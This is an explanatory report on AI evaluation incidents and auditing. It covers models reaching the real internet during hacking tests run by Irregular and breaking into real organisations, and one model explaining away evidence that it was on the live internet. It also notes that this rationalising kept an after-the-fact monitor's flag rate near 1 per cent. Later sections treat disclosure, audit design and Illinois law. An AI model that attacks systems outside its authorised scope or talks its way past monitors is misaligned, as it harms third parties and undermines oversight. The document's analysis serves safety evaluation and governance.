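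The claim about a single scenario is harder to accept. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and Irregular's detailed explanation mainly covers the one with the matching company name. Irregular may mean that one network fault affected several scenarios, but that is a different claim and more worrying for its other clients.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a related objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." He also pointed out that Irregular gives three explanations for the matching name: its staff made an oversight, the real domain was obscure, and new domains can appear after a scenario is written. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Irregular did not give the total number of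 incidents or dates for its corrective measures, and Woodward complained that an outside reader could not test any of its claims.

The companies also describe the fault differently. OpenAI and Meta call it a misconfiguration, while Anthropic also mentions a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular says realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it plans to document each exercise's setup more clearly with customers. So someone may have left the connection open on purpose, believing the client wanted it. If so, checking the environment against Irregular's own specification would have found nothing wrong.

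Irregular adds that the matching-name incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. That is a reasonable claim about the models' ability, but it seems too strong as a claim about their behaviour. In July Anthropic also attributed its incidents mainly to operational failure. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5 was reckless and that the model had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated exercise based on these events, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

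Google's model stopped in all three of its incidents, so Google did not regard them as misalignment. This is weak reassurance, because Anthropic's research model also stopped, but usually carried on with the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript. A model that stops half the time would still have a one in eight chance of stopping all three times.

### What an open connection does to a score

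A model that leaves its intended environment may no longer be doing the task the evaluator meant to measure. It can waste hours on real systems and fail an exercise it could have solved, or find tools or hints online and solve one it would otherwise have failed. The exercise itself may also be broken. In Opus 4.7's four runs, the model left the intended environment after it had trouble reaching its simulated target, so a failure there could reflect a fault in the environment more than the model's ability.

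The final score does not show any of this. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators have to examine everything an agent did during a run, including any shortcuts it took.

Suppose the evaluator gives Wren 50 runs at a hacking exercise and Wren succeeds in 20, a score of 40 per cent. The evaluator later finds that the environment had an open connection throughout. Network logs survive for 30 of the runs, with these results.

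| Runs | Number | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed inside the environment | 24 | 12 |
| Used the internet | 6 | 0 |
| No surviving logs | 20 | 8 |

If the evaluator counts the six stray runs as failures, Wren solved 12 of the 30 logged runs, or 40 per cent. If it discards them, Wren solved 12 of 24, or 50 per cent. Wren looked outside mainly when it was stuck, so discarding those runs removes mostly failures and raises the score. If the developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards at 50 per cent, whether Wren needs them depends on how the evaluator treats these six runs.

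The missing logs are an even bigger problem. With only 24 usable runs, the 95 per cent interval is about 30 to 70 per cent, compared with 26 to 54 per cent for the original 50. No calculation can recover what Wren would have done in a sealed environment, so the evaluator has to fix the fault and repeat the runs.

In the real case, stray runs were rare. Anthropic's first six were about 1 in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed, and Irregular reports fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At those rates, stray runs would hardly change the average score on a large benchmark. But the seven runs Anthropic eventually identified each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and evaluators seldom repeat such long exercises many times. If they ran one ten times, four stray runs would ruin the result. The published figures also count only runs that ended in unauthorised access. They leave out runs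 in which the model merely looked something up, though those scores might still be too high.

A fault can make comparisons between models unreliable even when it affected every client. If all the models had an open connection, their ranking might be roughly right, but their scores would not show whether any of them had crossed a threshold set for a sealed environment. Repairing the fault also makes later scores hard to compare with earlier ones. If Wren scores 40 per cent before the repair and its successor scores 35 per cent afterwards, the successor may be less capable, or it may only have lost access to online help.

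Models in a shared environment can also affect one another. OpenAI (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given models internet access during a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another developer's model had left exposed online, so its run depended partly on what that model had done.

In their reports on the Irregular incidents, Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not mention any corrected or withdrawn scores or identify which published results came from the affected environments. It is unclear whether any system card needed a correction. The companies may have judged that a few stray runs made no difference, as is likely for large benchmarks, but readers of the system cards can't know that unless the companies say so. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) makes the general point that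 a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

### Finding out later which runs were affected

Anthropic had to search millions of transcripts partly because it had no reliable list of the runs that had internet access. A commentary in SC Media proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run. Much of it would overlap with the minimum record for any published result, but it would also include the network policy actually in force, the list of permitted targets, whether other clients shared the environment, and where the evaluator keeps the logs. A contract that describes the environment as isolated can't replace this record, which is needed when that description turns out to be false.

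The commentary also proposes two contractual rights for clients. Most contracts require an evaluator to report an incident to a client only if it affects that client's own test. The first right would require the evaluator to also report a serious fault in any environment the client's runs had used, even if the fault came to light during another client's test. The second would let the client ask the evaluator to check all of the client's past runs against the faulty configuration.

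Suppose Wren's evaluator learns that version 7 of its environment had an open connection for six weeks. Its answers to three clients might look like this.

| Client | Total runs | Runs on version 7 | Runs that used the connection | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 400 | 150 | 3 | Repeat the 150 |
| Host | 120 | 0 | 0 | Results stand |
| Ministry | 80 | 80 | Unknown, because the logs are gone | Withdraw the score and repeat all 80 |

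Repeating just the developer's three stray runs would take less work, but it would give Wren a second attempt only at runs in which it had done poorly. The developer's score won't be comparable with the host's until the developer has repeated all 150 runs.

An answer is valuable to the host too, because without one it could not tell whether it was unaffected or had not been told. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients. Irregular could reasonably refuse to name clients to a reporter, but each client needs a direct answer about its own runs.

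These rights would cover only organisations that have a contract with the evaluator. The homework company relies on the developer's hacking score and may never have dealt with the evaluator. The developer should therefore promise to pass any notice on to every affiliate, host and customer that uses the result.

### Checking the environment before each run

The evaluator Irregular plans to review its environments before every run, including by checking whether a fictional name now belongs to a real organisation. The name check would catch newly registered domains but not an open connection.

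Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes practices that the company now asks of everyone who tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Evaluators should verify that the environment is isolated before each evaluation, have the model look for weaknesses in it under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. They should tell the model what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of assuring the model that it has no access. A live monitor should end any run that goes out of scope. Anthropic has resumed external cyber tests on these terms.

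The monitor should check network traffic as well as the model's own explanations. When Anthropic tried one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model kept stating that everything was simulated. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

Such changes make tests safer but can make new scores hard to compare with old ones. A model that has been told its limits may approach an exercise differently, and evaluators need a rule for scoring runs that the monitor stops. Counting them as failures would give a model stopped in the first minute the same score as one stopped close to a solution. The evaluator could rerun an older model under the new rules to measure how much the change affects the score.

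The UK's AI Security Institute made similar changes after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a reassessment of how the institute designs tests. On 1 October the institute announced it could resume most of its evaluations.

### A common form for disclosures

On 16 October, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask organisations to confirm that monitoring, logging and network limits work before restarting a model, and to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

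The agencies also define a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the model must have taken significant actions that nobody instructed and that breached the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The incidents in Irregular's tests probably qualify, because nobody had asked for an attack on a real company and the agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness that human error introduced. A developer could still argue that the models only followed instructions, since the evaluators had told them to break into a target and Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look.

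Even with a shared definition, companies could still count incidents differently and omit whatever they liked. The Record contrasts Irregular's account with the AI Security Institute's report on its own incident, which named the models, gave the events' number, nature and detection times, and committed the institute to an independent review. A common form could require those details, plus the safeguards in use, the number of stray runs, the total number of runs in the affected environment, the number of organisations reached, and any change to a published score.

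The form could also include a reference number for each underlying fault, which every affected company would cite. Readers could then see that four announcements shared a cause and still count each organisation that a model had broken into.

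## How internal and external auditors would check consistency

A disclosure form covers only the faults that someone has already found. To learn whether Wren's developer tested every channel, someone has to go through its records, which an outside evaluator normally has no contract to do. An evaluator tests the version it receives, while an auditor can ask whether that was the right version, which other versions exist, and whether the company did what it said it would.

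Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it, from verification, which establishes whether a particular claim is true. The audits they propose do both, using information the public can't see.

| | Evaluation | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The developer's testers or an outside evaluator | Staff who report to the board, sometimes with outside specialists | An independent organisation |
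| Who receives the report | Usually the safety team and the release committee | Senior managers and the board | The board and executives, sometimes a regulator; the public gets a summary |
| A typical conclusion about Wren | The chat app gives useful help with 2 per cent of harmful requests | The homework helper launched without a test that company policy requires | The developer's claim that it tests every channel is true of only three channels |

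A company can hire an outside firm to run its internal audit, so a report by an outside firm is not necessarily an external audit. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to reassure outsiders, however well the company separates them from its product teams.

### Internal audit

Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies routinely have internal auditors. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out how an AI developer could do the same. They credit Jonas Schuett with being among the first to argue, in 2024, that internal audit could cover risks that tests of a model miss. Schuett also expected trouble from fast release schedules, a shortage of technical skill, and founders who are used to getting their way.

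The head of audit reports to the board, so a manager whose launch might suffer cannot quietly rewrite the findings. In a corporate group, the audit team's authority depends on which board it reports to. A team that reports to the board of Wren's developer may have no authority at the homework company, whereas one that reports to the parent's board could audit both. Neither could audit the host without its agreement. Commitment 8 of the EU code requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of checking, but Gomez and colleagues note that it lets them choose who does it.

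After studying the company and rating its risks by likelihood and impact, the auditors draw up an "audit universe", a list of everything they could audit. Gomez and colleagues build theirs by working out how a harm could happen and which controls guard against it. For the risk that an outsider uses a model in a catastrophic cyberattack, their sample list has the hacking evaluation, the safety classifier, monitoring after release, incident response and the release decision.

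That list is organized by control and leaves out the channels. An auditor could find the developer's incident response satisfactory without noticing that it doesn't cover the host. Listing each of the five controls for each of Wren's four channels would give 20 items and make the missing ones obvious.

Nobody could audit all 20 in depth every year. The sample plan allows 100 days for the hacking evaluation, 100 for the classifier and 80 for incident response, so auditing just these three in four channels would take 1,120 days. Auditors therefore start with the controls on the highest-rated risks and ask the board to approve a plan that typically covers the next 12 months.

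Gomez and colleagues sort the audits themselves into reviews of the model, the systems around it and the company's governance.

| Review | What it examines | A question about Wren | How quickly the answer goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, refusals, classifiers | Do the developer's virus questions give the same result on the host's copy? | Quickly |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response | Would the host notice an attack that the chat app's monitors catch? | More slowly |
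| Governance | Who decides, who can object, who can overrule | Did anyone with authority approve the homework helper's filters? | Slowest |

Model reviews cost the most and delay releases the most, while governance reviews do both the least. But a cheaper review can mislead if it is the only one. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had still left known weaknesses unrepaired. A system review has a different limitation, because it can show that the company would notice a jailbreak but not how often jailbreaks work.

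System and governance reviews will probably find more inconsistencies per day of work than model reviews, because monitoring and approvals vary more between channels than the model does.

In-house auditors know the company and keep sensitive material inside it, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and compare the company with others, though it knows less about the systems and may get less access. Gomez and colleagues lean towards a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists when needed. The arrangement can also change over time. For example, the bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work, and had a largely in-house team by 2024. Neither internal nor external auditors should audit a filter they recently helped to build.

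Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit of Wren's hacking tests would happen once every three releases. They would keep the yearly cycle for governance and stable systems, audit fast-changing areas sooner after an incident or a jump in capability, and automate some system checks. A rapid review can address unexpected problems in six to eight weeks, but that is up to half the time between releases, which is too long to do one before every launch.

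Access determines how much the auditors can conclude. From the homework company's written procedures, they could confirm that it has a rule for updating filters, but they would need interviews and incident records to learn whether anyone follows it. Weights and detailed logs are the most dangerous material to share. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitored rooms with no outside connection, accounts that expire, and limits on how many queries an auditor can make. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not check.

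One technical check they list is whether the deployed weights are identical to those the safety testers used. Engineers can check this by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. The host's 8-bit copy of Wren would not match the original 16-bit file, so the auditor would need the hash of the 8-bit version that the developer approved.

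### Auditing the whole company from outside

Besides portfolio blindness and configuration drift, Brundage and colleagues give uneven security as a reason for auditing a company as a whole. A developer may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights gets Wren without any filters. The host and the ministry also hold copies, so the weights are only as safe as the least careful of the three organisations keeps them.

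They want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and systems. Hardware records can help auditors find forgotten channels, because a version missing from the company's list still has to run on some hardware. If Wren's known channels account for only 80 per cent of the processor time the developer uses to serve models, the auditor should ask what uses the rest.

Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Dependence is one of the homework helper's main risks, but in their view the California and New York laws omit this whole category of harm.

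The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) state how much confidence an audit gives. The costs are the authors' own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Scope | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions through an API, with classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | One system and the decisions about it | The company's word may be wrong, and practice may differ from the documents |
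| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; safety cases, decision records, interviews | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Problems may lie outside the sample, or the company may be hiding something |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, processes and relevant staff | Everything the company does | Sophisticated deception, or monitoring that someone has compromised |
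| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits | Everything, on the assumption that the company may cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and protecting trade secrets. That date has passed, but the forecast is not evidence that anyone has carried out such an audit. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, both with large investments. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

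Verifying a claim that Wren's channels are consistent probably requires an AAL-2 audit. An AAL-1 audit of the chat app could be thorough without examining the homework helper. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and use a statistical check, similar to a model equality test, to check that users get the same models the auditors examined.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire. Each finding should name the model version, safety settings and deployment route it depends on, and be reviewed again when any of these changes materially. An opinion on the chat app's safeguards would therefore have lapsed, or at least come into question, when Wren's developer loosened the biology filter.

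### Where the developer's auditor has no right to enter

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing developers. They exclude companies that only deploy or integrate someone else's model, and they say that hosting a service on which customers retrain models does not make a company a developer. Wren's host therefore falls outside the proposal, and the homework company probably does too.

The coding tool is a closer call because the paper's definition of a developer also includes companies that significantly extend a model's abilities, for example by adding tools. The host's customer might therefore qualify even though the host does not. The ministry's version belongs to the developer's portfolio because the developer trained it, but an auditor would still need the ministry's permission to enter its closed network.

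The paper starts with developers because an improvement to the model can benefit every product built on it, and because an audit of the homework company would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited Wren. In its account, separate checks on particular uses would supplement the developer's audit. No one is then clearly responsible for comparing the channels, since one auditor may see the developer's tests and another the host's filters.

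The simplest remedy is a contract under which the developer supplies Wren only if the host lets an auditor inspect its configuration and run tests. If the host won't admit a rival's auditor, the two companies could accept a report from an auditor the host appoints, provided that auditor uses the agreed tests. Failing that, the developer's auditor can buy an ordinary account and test the service from outside to measure what customers get, though these tests can't explain the results.

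Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a developer refuses access without a good reason. That seems harsh if the developer has no access to give. A fairer finding would be that the developer relies on a channel it has no right to inspect.

### One audit of Wren, step by step

The following illustrative procedure draws on the two proposals, though neither sets it out in this form, and all the numbers are invented. Suppose the developer hires an external auditor to check its claim that Wren meets the same standard against misuse in every channel. The host's contract allows testing, and the ministry will show documents to one auditor with security clearance.

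The auditor first asks for a list of all deployment channels and receives one with the four familiar channels. She then compares the list with the developer's bills and with records of who has copied or loaded the weights, and finds two more channels.

| Channel | On the list | In the weight-access records | In the billing records | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Used as the reference |
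| Homework helper | Yes | No | Yes | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Host's cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Ministry's version | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Preview for a travel company | No | No | Yes | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| In-house coding agent | No | Yes | No | 5 × 4 = 20 |

The auditor needs both the records of weight copies and the billing records. The copy records don't cover the homework helper and the travel preview, which send their requests to the developer's servers and never copy the weights, and the billing records don't cover the developer's own engineers, because nobody bills them. Neither would show a copy that the host had passed to somebody else, so she also asks the host for its access records.

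The risk score is the product of two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how likely existing tests are to have missed an important difference and one for how much harm that difference could do. Her budget covers testing the three highest-scoring channels. She also picks one of the other two at random, so that no team can count on escaping a test. The pick is the homework helper. She relies on the documents for the remaining channel, the ministry's version.

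She then repeats the attack on safeguards. She sends each channel a fresh random sample of 1,000 harmful requests from the same pool, using the same harness and grader. Before testing, she and the developer agree that no channel's rate of harmful answers may exceed the chat app's by 2 percentage points or more.

| Channel | Harmful answers | Difference from the chat app (points) | 90 per cent interval | Finding |
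|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 30 | | | Reference |
| Homework helper | 34 | 0.4 | −0.9 to 1.7 | Within the margin |
| Travel preview | 45 | 1.5 | 0.1 to 2.9 | Unresolved |
| Host's cloud | 70 | 4.0 | 2.4 to 5.6 | Outside the margin |

The preview is probably worse than the chat app, but the interval extends to both sides of the 2-point limit, so she can't say whether the preview meets the standard. She could run a larger test, but she should fix its size in advance, because adding requests until the result looks good would make it too easy to pass.

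The in-house agent needs a different check. Only staff can use it and it has no refusal filters, so its rate of harmful answers would mean little. The auditor looks for evidence that someone has tested it with its current tools, and finds that nobody has since it gained access to the company's code.

She then checks possible causes of the host's result one at a time. A second grader reads the transcripts and agrees with the first. The hash matches the approved 8-bit file, and testing that file behind the chat app's filters gives a rate close to the reference, so the lower precision is not the cause. The host's filter, however, is an old version. With the current version installed, a new sample produces 33 harmful answers, and the interval falls to between −1.0 and 1.6 points.

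Installing the filter fixes the service but not the cause of the problem. The host never heard of the update because its contract requires the developer to announce new checkpoints but not filter updates, so the host could miss another one next month.

The auditor sends her draft to the companies so they can correct factual errors, and she records any objections they still have. The final report names someone to deal with each gap.

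| Gap | Cause | Recommendation | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels missing from the list | Staff compiled it from product launches | Reconcile it with access and billing records every month | Developer's head of deployment |
| Host outside the margin | No duty to announce filter updates | Change the contract and retest after each update | Developer and host |
| Travel preview unresolved | Test too small | Run a larger test before extending the preview | Developer's safety team |
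| In-house agent untested with its present tools | No review when staff add tools | Test it now, and require a review for each new tool | Developer's head of engineering |
| No independent test of the ministry's version | No access to the network | Arrange one with cleared testers | Developer and ministry |

The auditor cannot confirm the developer's claim. She can say that the homework helper met the standard, that the host failed and then passed after a repair, and that the evidence does not support a conclusion about the other three. The board should get the full report. The host needs the part about its own service, and customers need at least a summary that names the channels she did not test.

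### What Illinois will require from 2028

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US state law requiring outside audits of large AI developers. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws have no comparable requirement.

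Law firms describe the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) describes audits of AI models. *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* (Berlinger and Correa, 2026) describes audits of developers' safety practices, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual audit of developers' compliance.

The statute supports the last description, but it limits the audit to section 10 of the act. In the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section". That is the version the Senate sent to the House, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments, so it should match what became law.

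Section 10 covers the safety framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. The audit does not have to cover incident reports or ownership statements, because they come under other sections, and it does not have to include new tests of a model. However, section 10 requires a developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework commits the developer to testing every channel, the auditor has to check whether the developer did so.

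The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

The duty does not cover affiliates or partners, though an affiliate's revenue can make the developer large enough to need an audit. The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, which could include the developer's contracts with the host and any test results the host has shared. The act gives the auditor no express right to enter the host's premises or question its staff. Its description of the internal controls mentions contractors, but a cloud company that sells access to Wren may be closer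 to a customer.

So Wren's developer could receive a clean audit even if the homework helper's filters were untested, as long as the framework didn't commit the developer to testing them.

A federal rule might eventually replace the Illinois procedure. The act lets a developer follow a designated federal standard instead, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. Those audits would have to cover incident reporting, which the state's own audit leaves out.

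### Objections to auditing

A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 2.5 per cent for an independent laboratory with $40 million. Interviews and document requests would also take the laboratory's safety staff away from other work. Delay is probably the more serious complaint, since an audit that lasts several months could finish after the next model's release. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of audits to their subject, with periodic reviews of governance, a review when a new model comes out, and automatic monitoring of settings that change daily. They also want wide participation, because otherwise careless companies would save money by skipping the audits that careful ones pay for.

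Confidentiality is also a reasonable concern. An auditor who knows how the filters work could leak a way round them, and one who serves several rivals could carry ideas between them. Companies already manage similar risks during mergers, when separate teams examine confidential files in closed environments. Software can also let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Protecting secrets can also make auditing harder. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, which could leave an auditor unable to document a finding that the company disputes.

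There is not yet a good answer to who should pay the auditor. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. A single $1 million audit would supply a quarter of the income of a firm that earns $4 million a year. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, to inspect auditors and have the power to withdraw their credentials. At AAL-3, they would also require someone other than the audited company to pay, but they call for research into how to arrange this.

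Few people have the skills for this work, and many of those who do own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar only the lead auditor from owning shares in the company being audited and have everyone else disclose theirs. A lead auditor could bring in security firms, biologists and university researchers for particular tasks. This would make more qualified people available, but if several lead auditors hire the same specialist, one mistake by that specialist could affect all their reports, as the faulty environment at Irregular did.

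Auditors also need criteria to audit against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI, and that existing laws mostly require companies to have policies without specifying how good they must be. Consistency is easier to audit than safety in this respect, because an auditor can start with the developer's own standard and an agreed margin. But a company could pass by applying a poor standard in every channel. An auditor who reports that Wren's channels all fall within 2 percentage points of one another should therefore also report the rates themselves, since channels with rates near 30 per cent could pass the same test as channels with rates near 3 per cent.
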